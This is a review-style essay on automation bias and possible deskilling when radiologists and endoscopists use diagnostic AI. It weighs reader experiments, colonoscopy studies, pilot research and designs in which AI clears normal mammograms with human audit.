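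In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

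The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so it combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they think is an AI rather than to a working product. Putting a mammogram in the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

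A British experiment avoids most of these problems. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had made real mistakes on 28 of the mammograms, missing the cancer on 14 and raising a false alarm on the other 14.

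| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, of 14 the AI missed | 71% (10) | 39% (5 or 6) |
| Healthy women passed, of 14 the AI flagged | 21% (3) | 39% (5 or 6) |

Reading alone, these readers caught most of the cancers the AI missed, but the number fell by nearly half when its output was on the screen. Eye-tracking suggests that they also searched a little less, as fixations (pauses of the gaze) on those cancers fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have seen some of the tumours and decided that, without a mark from the AI, they weren't worth a recall.

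In the second row of the table, readers recalled fewer of the women the AI had wrongly flagged, which doesn't fit the idea that they simply follow the AI. One explanation is that a mark with a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and only two did with AI. Another explanation is that the AI session always came second, and readers may have been less willing to recall women in general by then. That would also account for part of the lost sensitivity.

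AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment with subtler errors, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice that the researchers had secretly changed by one BI-RADS category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the altered advice about a third of the time. Both this experiment and the British one support the finding that wrong advice sways radiologists, though the effect varies a lot with the study's design.

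The advice in all three experiments was wrong far more often than it would be in screening, where most women are healthy and the AI is usually right about them. Readers in actual screening would therefore have more reason to trust the AI. They might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

### Why a second opinion can make a radiologist worse

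*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether radiologists and AI together do better than either alone. In theory they should, because people and AI make partly different mistakes. Seeing the AI's opinion also shouldn't, in theory, make radiologists less accurate on average, because they could always ignore it.

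In the largest of these experiments, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates of how likely each abnormality was (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The AI alone agreed with a panel of five chest specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their readings on average, but showing them the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

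The radiologists' answers moved 18% closer to the AI's estimates when they could see them. They did better when the estimate strongly indicated that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist arrives at a final estimate:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

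"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds, before seeing the AI's output, that the abnormality is present. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely that output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reader has b and d equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that they hadn't already taken into account. The estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. They also treated its output as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image.

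Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output is four times as likely if an abnormality is present than if it is absent. If the output is entirely new evidence, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 50%. If the AI has reacted to the same faint shadow as the radiologist, the estimate should stay at 20%. With the estimated values, the radiologist's estimate is about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

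Giving the AI too little weight is the less harmful of these two errors. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who made only that error would still benefit from the AI's advice. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can make the advice harmful. Readers who see only the scans the AI didn't clear could count evidence twice in another way. They may become more suspicious of a scan because the AI didn't clear it, and then more suspicious again because of its high score, although both reflect the same judgement by the AI.

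*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight, both in a new experiment and in a reanalysis of the chest X-ray data. These results don't necessarily contradict the mammography experiments, in which readers trusted the AI too much, because a reader who gives the AI too little weight on average can still follow it when it is badly wrong. The format of the advice may also matter, since a single suggested category is easier to adopt outright than a list of probabilities.

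### What experience protects against

Two further experiments compared novices with more experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false alarms from AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast cases with right or wrong AI risk estimates. The table shows their results alongside those of Dratsch and of Pesapane's group.

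| | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct category with right advice, then wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Mammograms: altered advice followed when shown first | 42% | 30% |
| Brain scans: harmless findings rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false alarm | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
| Written breast cases: correct management with right advice, then wrong advice | 77%, 45% | 91%, 89% |

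Experience helped readers catch AI errors in every row of the table. On real images, it helped most with the brain scans, where the AI raised false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues similarly found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high.

Experience may work better against false alarms than against missed tumours because a false alarm marks a particular spot, which an expert can recognise as harmless. When the AI misses a tumour, the expert has to search without a prompt. The experienced NHS readers in the British experiment still missed nearly half of the AI-missed cancers they had caught before. The experiment didn't include novices, who might have missed even more.

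The senior trainees in the last row did resist false reassurance. On the cases with cancer, they chose the right management 96% of the time when the AI's estimate was wrong. Junior trainees did so 92% of the time when the estimate was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. The text described the abnormality, though, so the trainees didn't have to find it. The experiment shows that training helps people judge a finding they know about, but to catch a missed tumour, a reader also has to find it.

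It also shows the difference between reading well and knowing when to distrust the AI. The trainees rated their trust in each estimate from 1 to 5. Senior trainees gave a median of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, while junior trainees gave medians of 4 and 3. So the junior trainees had some sense that the wrong estimates were less reliable, but they often followed them anyway.

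The chest X-ray data provide the largest test of whether good readers use AI well. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal's group. AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', but none of years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or familiarity with AI predicted whom it would help. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, but they didn't gain reliably more or less from it than the others.

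Yu and colleagues also explain why other studies may wrongly find that weak readers benefit most. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a few scans will probably do better on them next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same scans to measure both skill and improvement, that recovery looks like a benefit from AI. When Yu and colleagues used separate scans, the link between weaker skill and greater benefit was no longer statistically significant.

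The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability estimates were less than 20 points off on a 100-point scale, they reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When they were more than 80 points off, which was very rare, they increased that error by 16.8 points. Overestimates raised the radiologists' error more than underestimates of the same size, the opposite of what the British mammography results would suggest. But this measure treats errors in either direction as equally bad and doesn't count missed disease separately.

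Radiologists may use AI better if they know their own limits. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. A service's best readers may therefore not be the ones who handle AI advice best. To choose readers to oversee an AI system, the service would need to test them with the AI, on scans where the AI is wrong.

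### Remedies at the screen

In the Milan experiment, having radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's advice barely reduced how often they followed altered advice. They followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own reading. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming an opinion first as the available protection that takes the fewest resources. But committing to an answer seems to offer little protection if the reader is free to change it afterwards.

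Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output could still help people search the whole image, though an experiment with altered categories doesn't test this well. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers in MASAI, a Swedish trial, looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. The trial got good results with this order but didn't compare it with any other.

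Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, did better in Milan. Radiologists using them followed the altered advice about half as often (in 17.8% of readings when the advice came first). But this result may overstate how much heatmaps help in practice. The radiologists always used them in the last of three sessions, after seeing the same mammograms twice. Also, the researchers had altered the AI's category, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original judgement and could expose the error. When a real system misses a tumour, its heatmap is likely to leave the tumour uncoloured too.

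Another idea is to show how reliable each AI prediction is. At the RSNA radiology conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a display with separate zones for reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and cases where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. This design fits the chest X-ray results, in which the AI did harm when it was unsure. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an average sensitivity of 95% with the display (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI.

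The comparison with unassisted reading indicates that the researchers tested the display on readers as well as on the model, but Bahl says larger reader studies are needed. Without AI, a third of the scans called normal were cancers, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening list. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly, which is odd after such a large rise in sensitivity and may mean that the study was small. The study also gives no separate result for scans on which the AI was confident and wrong. The display could make those errors worse, because it would label a false reassurance as reliable.

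A service could also hide the AI's output on scans where that output is likely to mislead. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that learns when extra information would improve a person's decision. On standard data sets, showing information selectively worked better than always or never showing it. In two studies with people, letting the software choose when to show information could work better than letting people choose for themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow advice less when they haven't asked for it.

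Training and warnings have weaker support. Before the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. On average, they still gained nothing from its advice. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either. Dratsch has suggested showing probabilities, explaining how the system reaches its results and making users feel accountable, according to RSNA. The chest X-ray experiment already included versions of all three, though a bonus doesn't create the same accountability as being responsible for a patient.

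General warnings don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Training on specific errors might work better, such as tumours that a particular product has missed at the reader's own hospital. Pesapane proposes that radiologists record every disagreement with the AI, which would supply examples for this training. None of these experiments tested whether such training works.

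### Give each scan to one or the other

If radiologists and AI combine their opinions badly, a service could divide the scans between them. The AI would decide the scans it classifies with high confidence, and radiologists would read the rest without its advice, so nobody would have to judge whether to believe a particular AI output. This is the best argument for autonomous clearing, because it could improve decisions as well as save time.

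Agarwal and colleagues calculated how this division would work for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can indicate pneumonia. For each X-ray, they chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, weighing the cost of mistakes against $10 for the radiologist's time. Even when they assigned an extremely high cost to a missed diagnosis, the best plan used a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and the radiologist usually worked without AI. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray alone, the most accurate plan produced fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 per patient.

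When the AI's estimate strongly indicated that the abnormality was absent, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see the estimate, but when the estimate was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Radiologists also took 4% longer when they could see the estimate. If they had combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested people on fact-checking and found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident. Showing people the AI's predictions on the other cases had almost no further benefit. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction.

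*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) applies the idea to mammograms, with an AI that clears the least suspicious scans, sends the most suspicious for recall, or does both. In its projections, this can improve results even if the AI is no more accurate than the radiologist. Clearing scans removes the false alarms the radiologist would have raised on them. This benefit can outweigh the harm from missed cancers if the AI clears few cancers that the radiologist would have caught.

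Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol also call in an editorial for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

The calculations have important gaps. The chest X-ray plan considers one abnormality at a time, but an AI that clears a whole X-ray has to rule out all of them with confidence. The plan measures accuracy by agreement with specialists, so it doesn't count disease that they overlooked. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining X-rays as they read the full mix, although Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work might change what readers expect.

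Reading scans with AI's help can also work well, as it did in MASAI and on the scans left for radiologists in AITIC. The evidence for letting AI decide the most clearly normal scans is therefore better than the evidence for withholding its advice on the rest. For mammograms, withholding it could cause radiologists to miss many of the extra cancers that AI helps them find.

Reading the remaining scans without AI would also give radiologists unaided practice on the difficult cases, which matters if relying on AI weakens their skill. But if the list contains only scans that the AI didn't clear, readers will still know that it didn't clear the one in front of them. A service could mix in some scans that the AI would have cleared, without telling readers which they were. If these made up a quarter of the list, the reader in the AITIC example would read about 2,430 scans a year instead of 1,820,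 and the workload would fall by about 51% instead of 64%.

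## Does working with AI weaken unaided skill?

Concern about how automation affects the people who supervise it long predates AI in radiology. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then leave people the parts the designers couldn't automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

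People are bad at both monitoring a machine and taking over from it. They can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years but has since only monitored it may have become an inexperienced operator again. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so that person has to take over when the job requires more skill than usual.

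Bainbridge thought that mental skills would fade as well as manual ones. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn good ways to control a process by trying them and seeing what happens. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had learned to control the process by hand, but the next generation would never have had that practice. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

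Like plant operators, readers in a service where AI clears normal scans on its own would have to take over if the AI failed. But they would still read scans every day, including nearly all those with cancer, while plant operators largely stop controlling the plant. How far Bainbridge's argument applies to these readers depends on whether skill fades when people do less of a task, or only when they stop doing it or let a machine guide them through it.

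### Pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots leave much of each flight to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may retain these mental skills better if they keep thinking about the flight while the automation flies.

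Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found more damage to hand-flying skill in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience.

Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared groups with different jobs, so their result has the same weakness as the studies of how many scans a radiologist reads. Together, the two studies still suggest that a well-learned physical skill becomes less precise, but doesn't disappear, when pilots rarely practice it, and that reasoning suffers if they stop following what the machine is doing.

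It isn't clear which of these skills reading a scan resembles. Spotting a tumour is partly a practised perceptual skill, so it may last, as hand-flying does. Working out that an AI system has begun to fail on images from a new X-ray machine is closer to the tasks Casner's pilots did badly.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. AI can mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

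Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI.

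| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89), which corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

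Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues note that detection also fell most at the centres with the highest starting rates, which could be regression to the mean, since a group that does unusually well in one period will probably do less well in the next. That might explain why those centres fell most, but not why the average fell.

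### What else changed that winter

The study's before-and-after comparison could be misleading because Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than the earlier patients. Statistical adjustment could only partly correct for this, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall in adenoma detection.

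The recorded differences don't all support this explanation. The second group was slightly younger, which lowers detection, but it also included more men, who have more adenomas.

Detection was also lower than expected on days with AI. A randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20%, so if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, detection on those days should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, below even the old rate without AI. Unless the device did much less at these centres than in that trial, something lowered detection both with and without AI. The cause could have been a change in patients, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

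There is also little sign that the endoscopists missed more of the most serious growths, advanced adenomas and cancers. They found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. But they found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half in the number found per colonoscopy.

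### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These endoscopists still did 648 colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, down from 795 before. They had also stopped doing screening procedures, which the study didn't count, so their unaided practice may have shrunk by more than those figures show. But doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate because they practised somewhat less for three months.

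Budzyń and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might search less carefully without it.

That habit should widen the gap between days with and without AI, since it does harm only when the AI is off. The gap was 13% in Poland, compared with about 20% in the device's own trial. The Polish figure is also weak evidence because it is imprecise and could easily be due to chance. The records don't include how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they hurried.

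What a service should do depends on whether endoscopists have lost skill or are just paying less attention. They could correct a lapse in attention the same day, but would need practice to rebuild lost skill. A three-month study in which they still used AI on other days can't separate the two.

In a letter responding to the study and sharing its title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to others, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but if the Polish endoscopists did shift their attention, the study shows no benefit from it.

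In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may never develop the search patterns of good endoscopists. They also note that AI has done little to help doctors find serrated polyps. The Polish study's detection rate excluded one type, sessile serrated lesions.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They compare their result with Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of pilots. But they call their own study hypothesis-generating and say that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

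They also think any loss of unaided skill may distort the trials that made AI look useful. Endoscopists in those trials often work with AI on some patients and without it on others. If exposure to AI makes them worse at working without it, the comparison group does worse than it otherwise would, and AI's benefit looks larger than it is. The same bias could affect any AI trial in which the same people read for both groups, including trials in breast screening.

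### Norway and Japan found no decline

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial designed to follow endoscopists after they lost access to AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had already done more than 1,000 procedures, and the other seven were less experienced. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

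The experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one after AI were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), adjusted for differences between the endoscopists but not between their patients. A lasting fall of more than about five percentage points therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Of all 13 endoscopists, six did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed the same.

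Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may disappear once people stop. In the experienced group, the average procedure in the last phase took place about four months after the average procedure with AI, which leaves time for a temporary effect to fade.

Another possible reason the experienced Norwegians lost no skill is that they never relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate while it was on, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The trial may therefore be weak evidence of what happens to people who depend on AI.

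A Japanese study fits less well with the idea that harm lasts only as long as people use AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, endoscopists worked both with and without AI during the same period. Yet detection didn't decline in 2,356 procedures done without AI. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived improved over time, and the rest showed no significant change. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

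However, people can improve over three years for ordinary reasons, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre, excluded beginners and involved people who had developed the AI. It also describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, which can't be right, because all 19 were highly experienced.

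*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different concern, that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In those data, endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas too. But distraction is unlikely to have made them overlook half of all cancers, which are usually much easier to see than small polyps. More probably, patients in the two groups differed in some way that the matching didn't capture.

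The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. The findings conflict less on lasting loss of skill, since the Polish study didn't test for it and the other two found none. It is still unclear whether people search less well without AI during a period when they often have it.

### Three radiologists stop using AI

Radiology has some direct evidence. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied three senior radiologists who had reported 980 chest CT scans before ever using AI for such scans. The radiologists then spent about 26 months using AI to find lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. Each reread their own old scans without AI when they stopped using it, and again after three months of working without it.

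The table sets their results beside those from colonoscopy. The outcomes differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: adenoma found | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced: polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced: polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
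| Chest CT: nodule reported | 37.8% | not measured | 26.5% on stopping, 43.2% three months later |

The first fall is nearly twice the Polish one in percentage points, and the radiologists read the same scans each time, unlike in the Polish study. But if AI had weakened the radiologists' skill, recovery in three months would be surprisingly quick, and lost skill wouldn't explain why they ended up reporting more nodules than they had at the start. A change in attention, or in which spots they thought worth mentioning, fits better. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less.

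The reading conditions also changed. The radiologists first read the scans to report on real patients, but later read the images alone, with no patient waiting for a result. By the third reading, they had already seen each scan twice. Nobody checked which nodules were real, so the fall could mean that the radiologists missed more nodules or raised fewer false alarms.

Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be a vulnerable period just after AI use stops. This conclusion is sensible as a precaution drawn from a study of three people, and it agrees with Pedersen's suggestion that the harm is temporary.

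Two reviews from October 2026 found little other evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified direct evidence only in the Polish study, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports none for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The CT study followed radiologists for more than two years, but it measured what they reported, not whether they were right. To find out whether AI erodes skill in breast screening, researchers would have to test readers on mammograms with known outcomes before they start using AI, then retest them without it years later.

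### Can AI make people better without it?

AI could also help radiologists improve their unaided skill. They may not learn for years that they missed a cancer, but if a radiologist has judged a scan normal and the AI then marks a tumour, the correction comes within seconds. Bainbridge's point that people learn by seeing the results of what they do would then count in favour of AI.

Results from the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists show how hard such learning is to prove. They found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI and 36.3% after they stopped using it, so they seem to have kept more than half of what they gained with it. But the three endoscopists with the lowest rates before AI did at most 25 procedures each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When the analysis adjusted for who did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before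 AI (1.03 times, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That figure isn't adjusted for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. With so few procedures from three of the seven endoscopists, the trial could also have missed a modest gain or loss.

The Japanese endoscopists whose unaided performance improved may have learned from AI, as the editorial suggests, or from three more years of practice. The study had no group that never used AI, so its results can't separate the two effects.

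For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 staff at a Swedish hospital, who thought that AI had improved junior radiologists' diagnostic skills. One radiologist said that it made newcomers more confident. But greater confidence doesn't show greater skill, and nobody tested the juniors without AI.

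There is better evidence that people learn from prepared cases. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* describes 26 readers who judged thyroid nodules before and after studying 3,000 cases on their own. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. The 18 radiology residents improved from 69.9% to 74.2%, while the eight readers from other departments didn't improve significantly. Sensitivity stayed at about 70%, so any gain came from flagging fewer harmless nodules. The group's accuracy then reached 75.8% when they used AI, but that further rise reflects the AI's help rather than what the readers had learned.

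*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is hard to interpret for the same reason. Eight radiology residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their usual software. This comparison can show how well trainees work with AI, but measuring what they retain requires a later test without it.

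Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, while the others scored 67%. Because the trial was randomised, AI very probably caused the difference. This is clearer evidence for never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, than anything from radiology.

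However, that evidence comes from a short task in a different field, with an assistant that could do the work for people. A trainee who reads a mammogram before seeing the AI's marks still has to try, and may learn more from the correction than one who sees the marks first. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, accepts that radiologists can hand some tasks to machines but argues that they need to understand a task well enough to notice when the machine gets it wrong. The engineers' difficulty finding errors gives that argument some support.

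### Less practice, or less unaided practice?

In all the clinical studies here, AI advised people on cases that they still examined. Autonomous clearing instead removes some scans completely and leaves clinicians the rest. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes two ways AI might weaken clinicians. They may have fewer chances to repeat their work, get corrected and consolidate what they know, or the machine's advice may distort their judgement. Clearing certainly reduces repetition, but it needn't involve any advice.

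The table applies this to the earlier example of a mammogram reader whose service adopts AITIC's clearing rule, assuming the same readers share the workload equally.

| | Scans read a year | Read without AI | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 32 |
| AI advises on every scan | 5,000 | 0 | about 32 |
| AI clears some, people read the rest alone | 1,820 | 1,820 | about 30 |
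| AI clears some and advises on the rest | 1,820 | 0 | about 30 |

Clearing can be better for skill than ordinary AI assistance, judged by how much unaided practice readers get. In the third row, readers examine 1,820 scans a year without AI marks, and these include nearly all the cancers. The habit that may explain the Polish result, relying on a prompt that doesn't come, has no obvious way to develop there. Readers could still become complacent in other ways, such as by assuming that the AI has already dealt with everything easy.

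The colonoscopy studies therefore provide little evidence about how losing practice affects skill, though clearing normal scans is certain to reduce practice. The Polish endoscopists had less unaided practice for only three months, and none of the studies took away two-thirds of anyone's cases. The reading-volume studies and Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of pilots are more relevant. They suggest that precision declines gradually with less practice, which for mammogram readers would probably mean mostly more false alarms.

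But AITIC belongs in the fourth row, since its radiologists had AI's help with every scan they read. They would lose practice and could also come to depend on the AI's marks. If the Polish result is real, it applies to this arrangement, though clearing wouldn't be the cause of the harm. Switching off the advice might protect readers' skill, but they could then miss many of the extra cancers that AI helps them find.

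In the last two rows, the effect could be larger on trainees, who would have to learn what normal breasts look like from the shorter list. If the AI also marks the suspicious spots, they get little practice at searching without help. None of the studies of endoscopists or radiologists tested that combination.

Some experienced readers would stop reading scans altogether, and the closest comparison for them is a group of accountants. Scientific American also reports a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system had done those tasks for them instead of advising them, just as AI that clears normal scans does the reading itself. In the earlier example of a service that cuts its readers from 20 to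 seven, the seven would keep practising on harder scans, but the 13 who left would stop practising, as the accountants had.

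## How can a service audit cleared scans and stay able to take over?

Skilled readers can't correct a mistake on a scan they never see. A service that lets AI clear scans therefore has to send some of those scans back to people and keep enough readers to take over if it switches the AI off. Having people read a random sample of the cleared scans can reveal what the AI missed and help readers stay ready to take over by giving them practice on normal scans.

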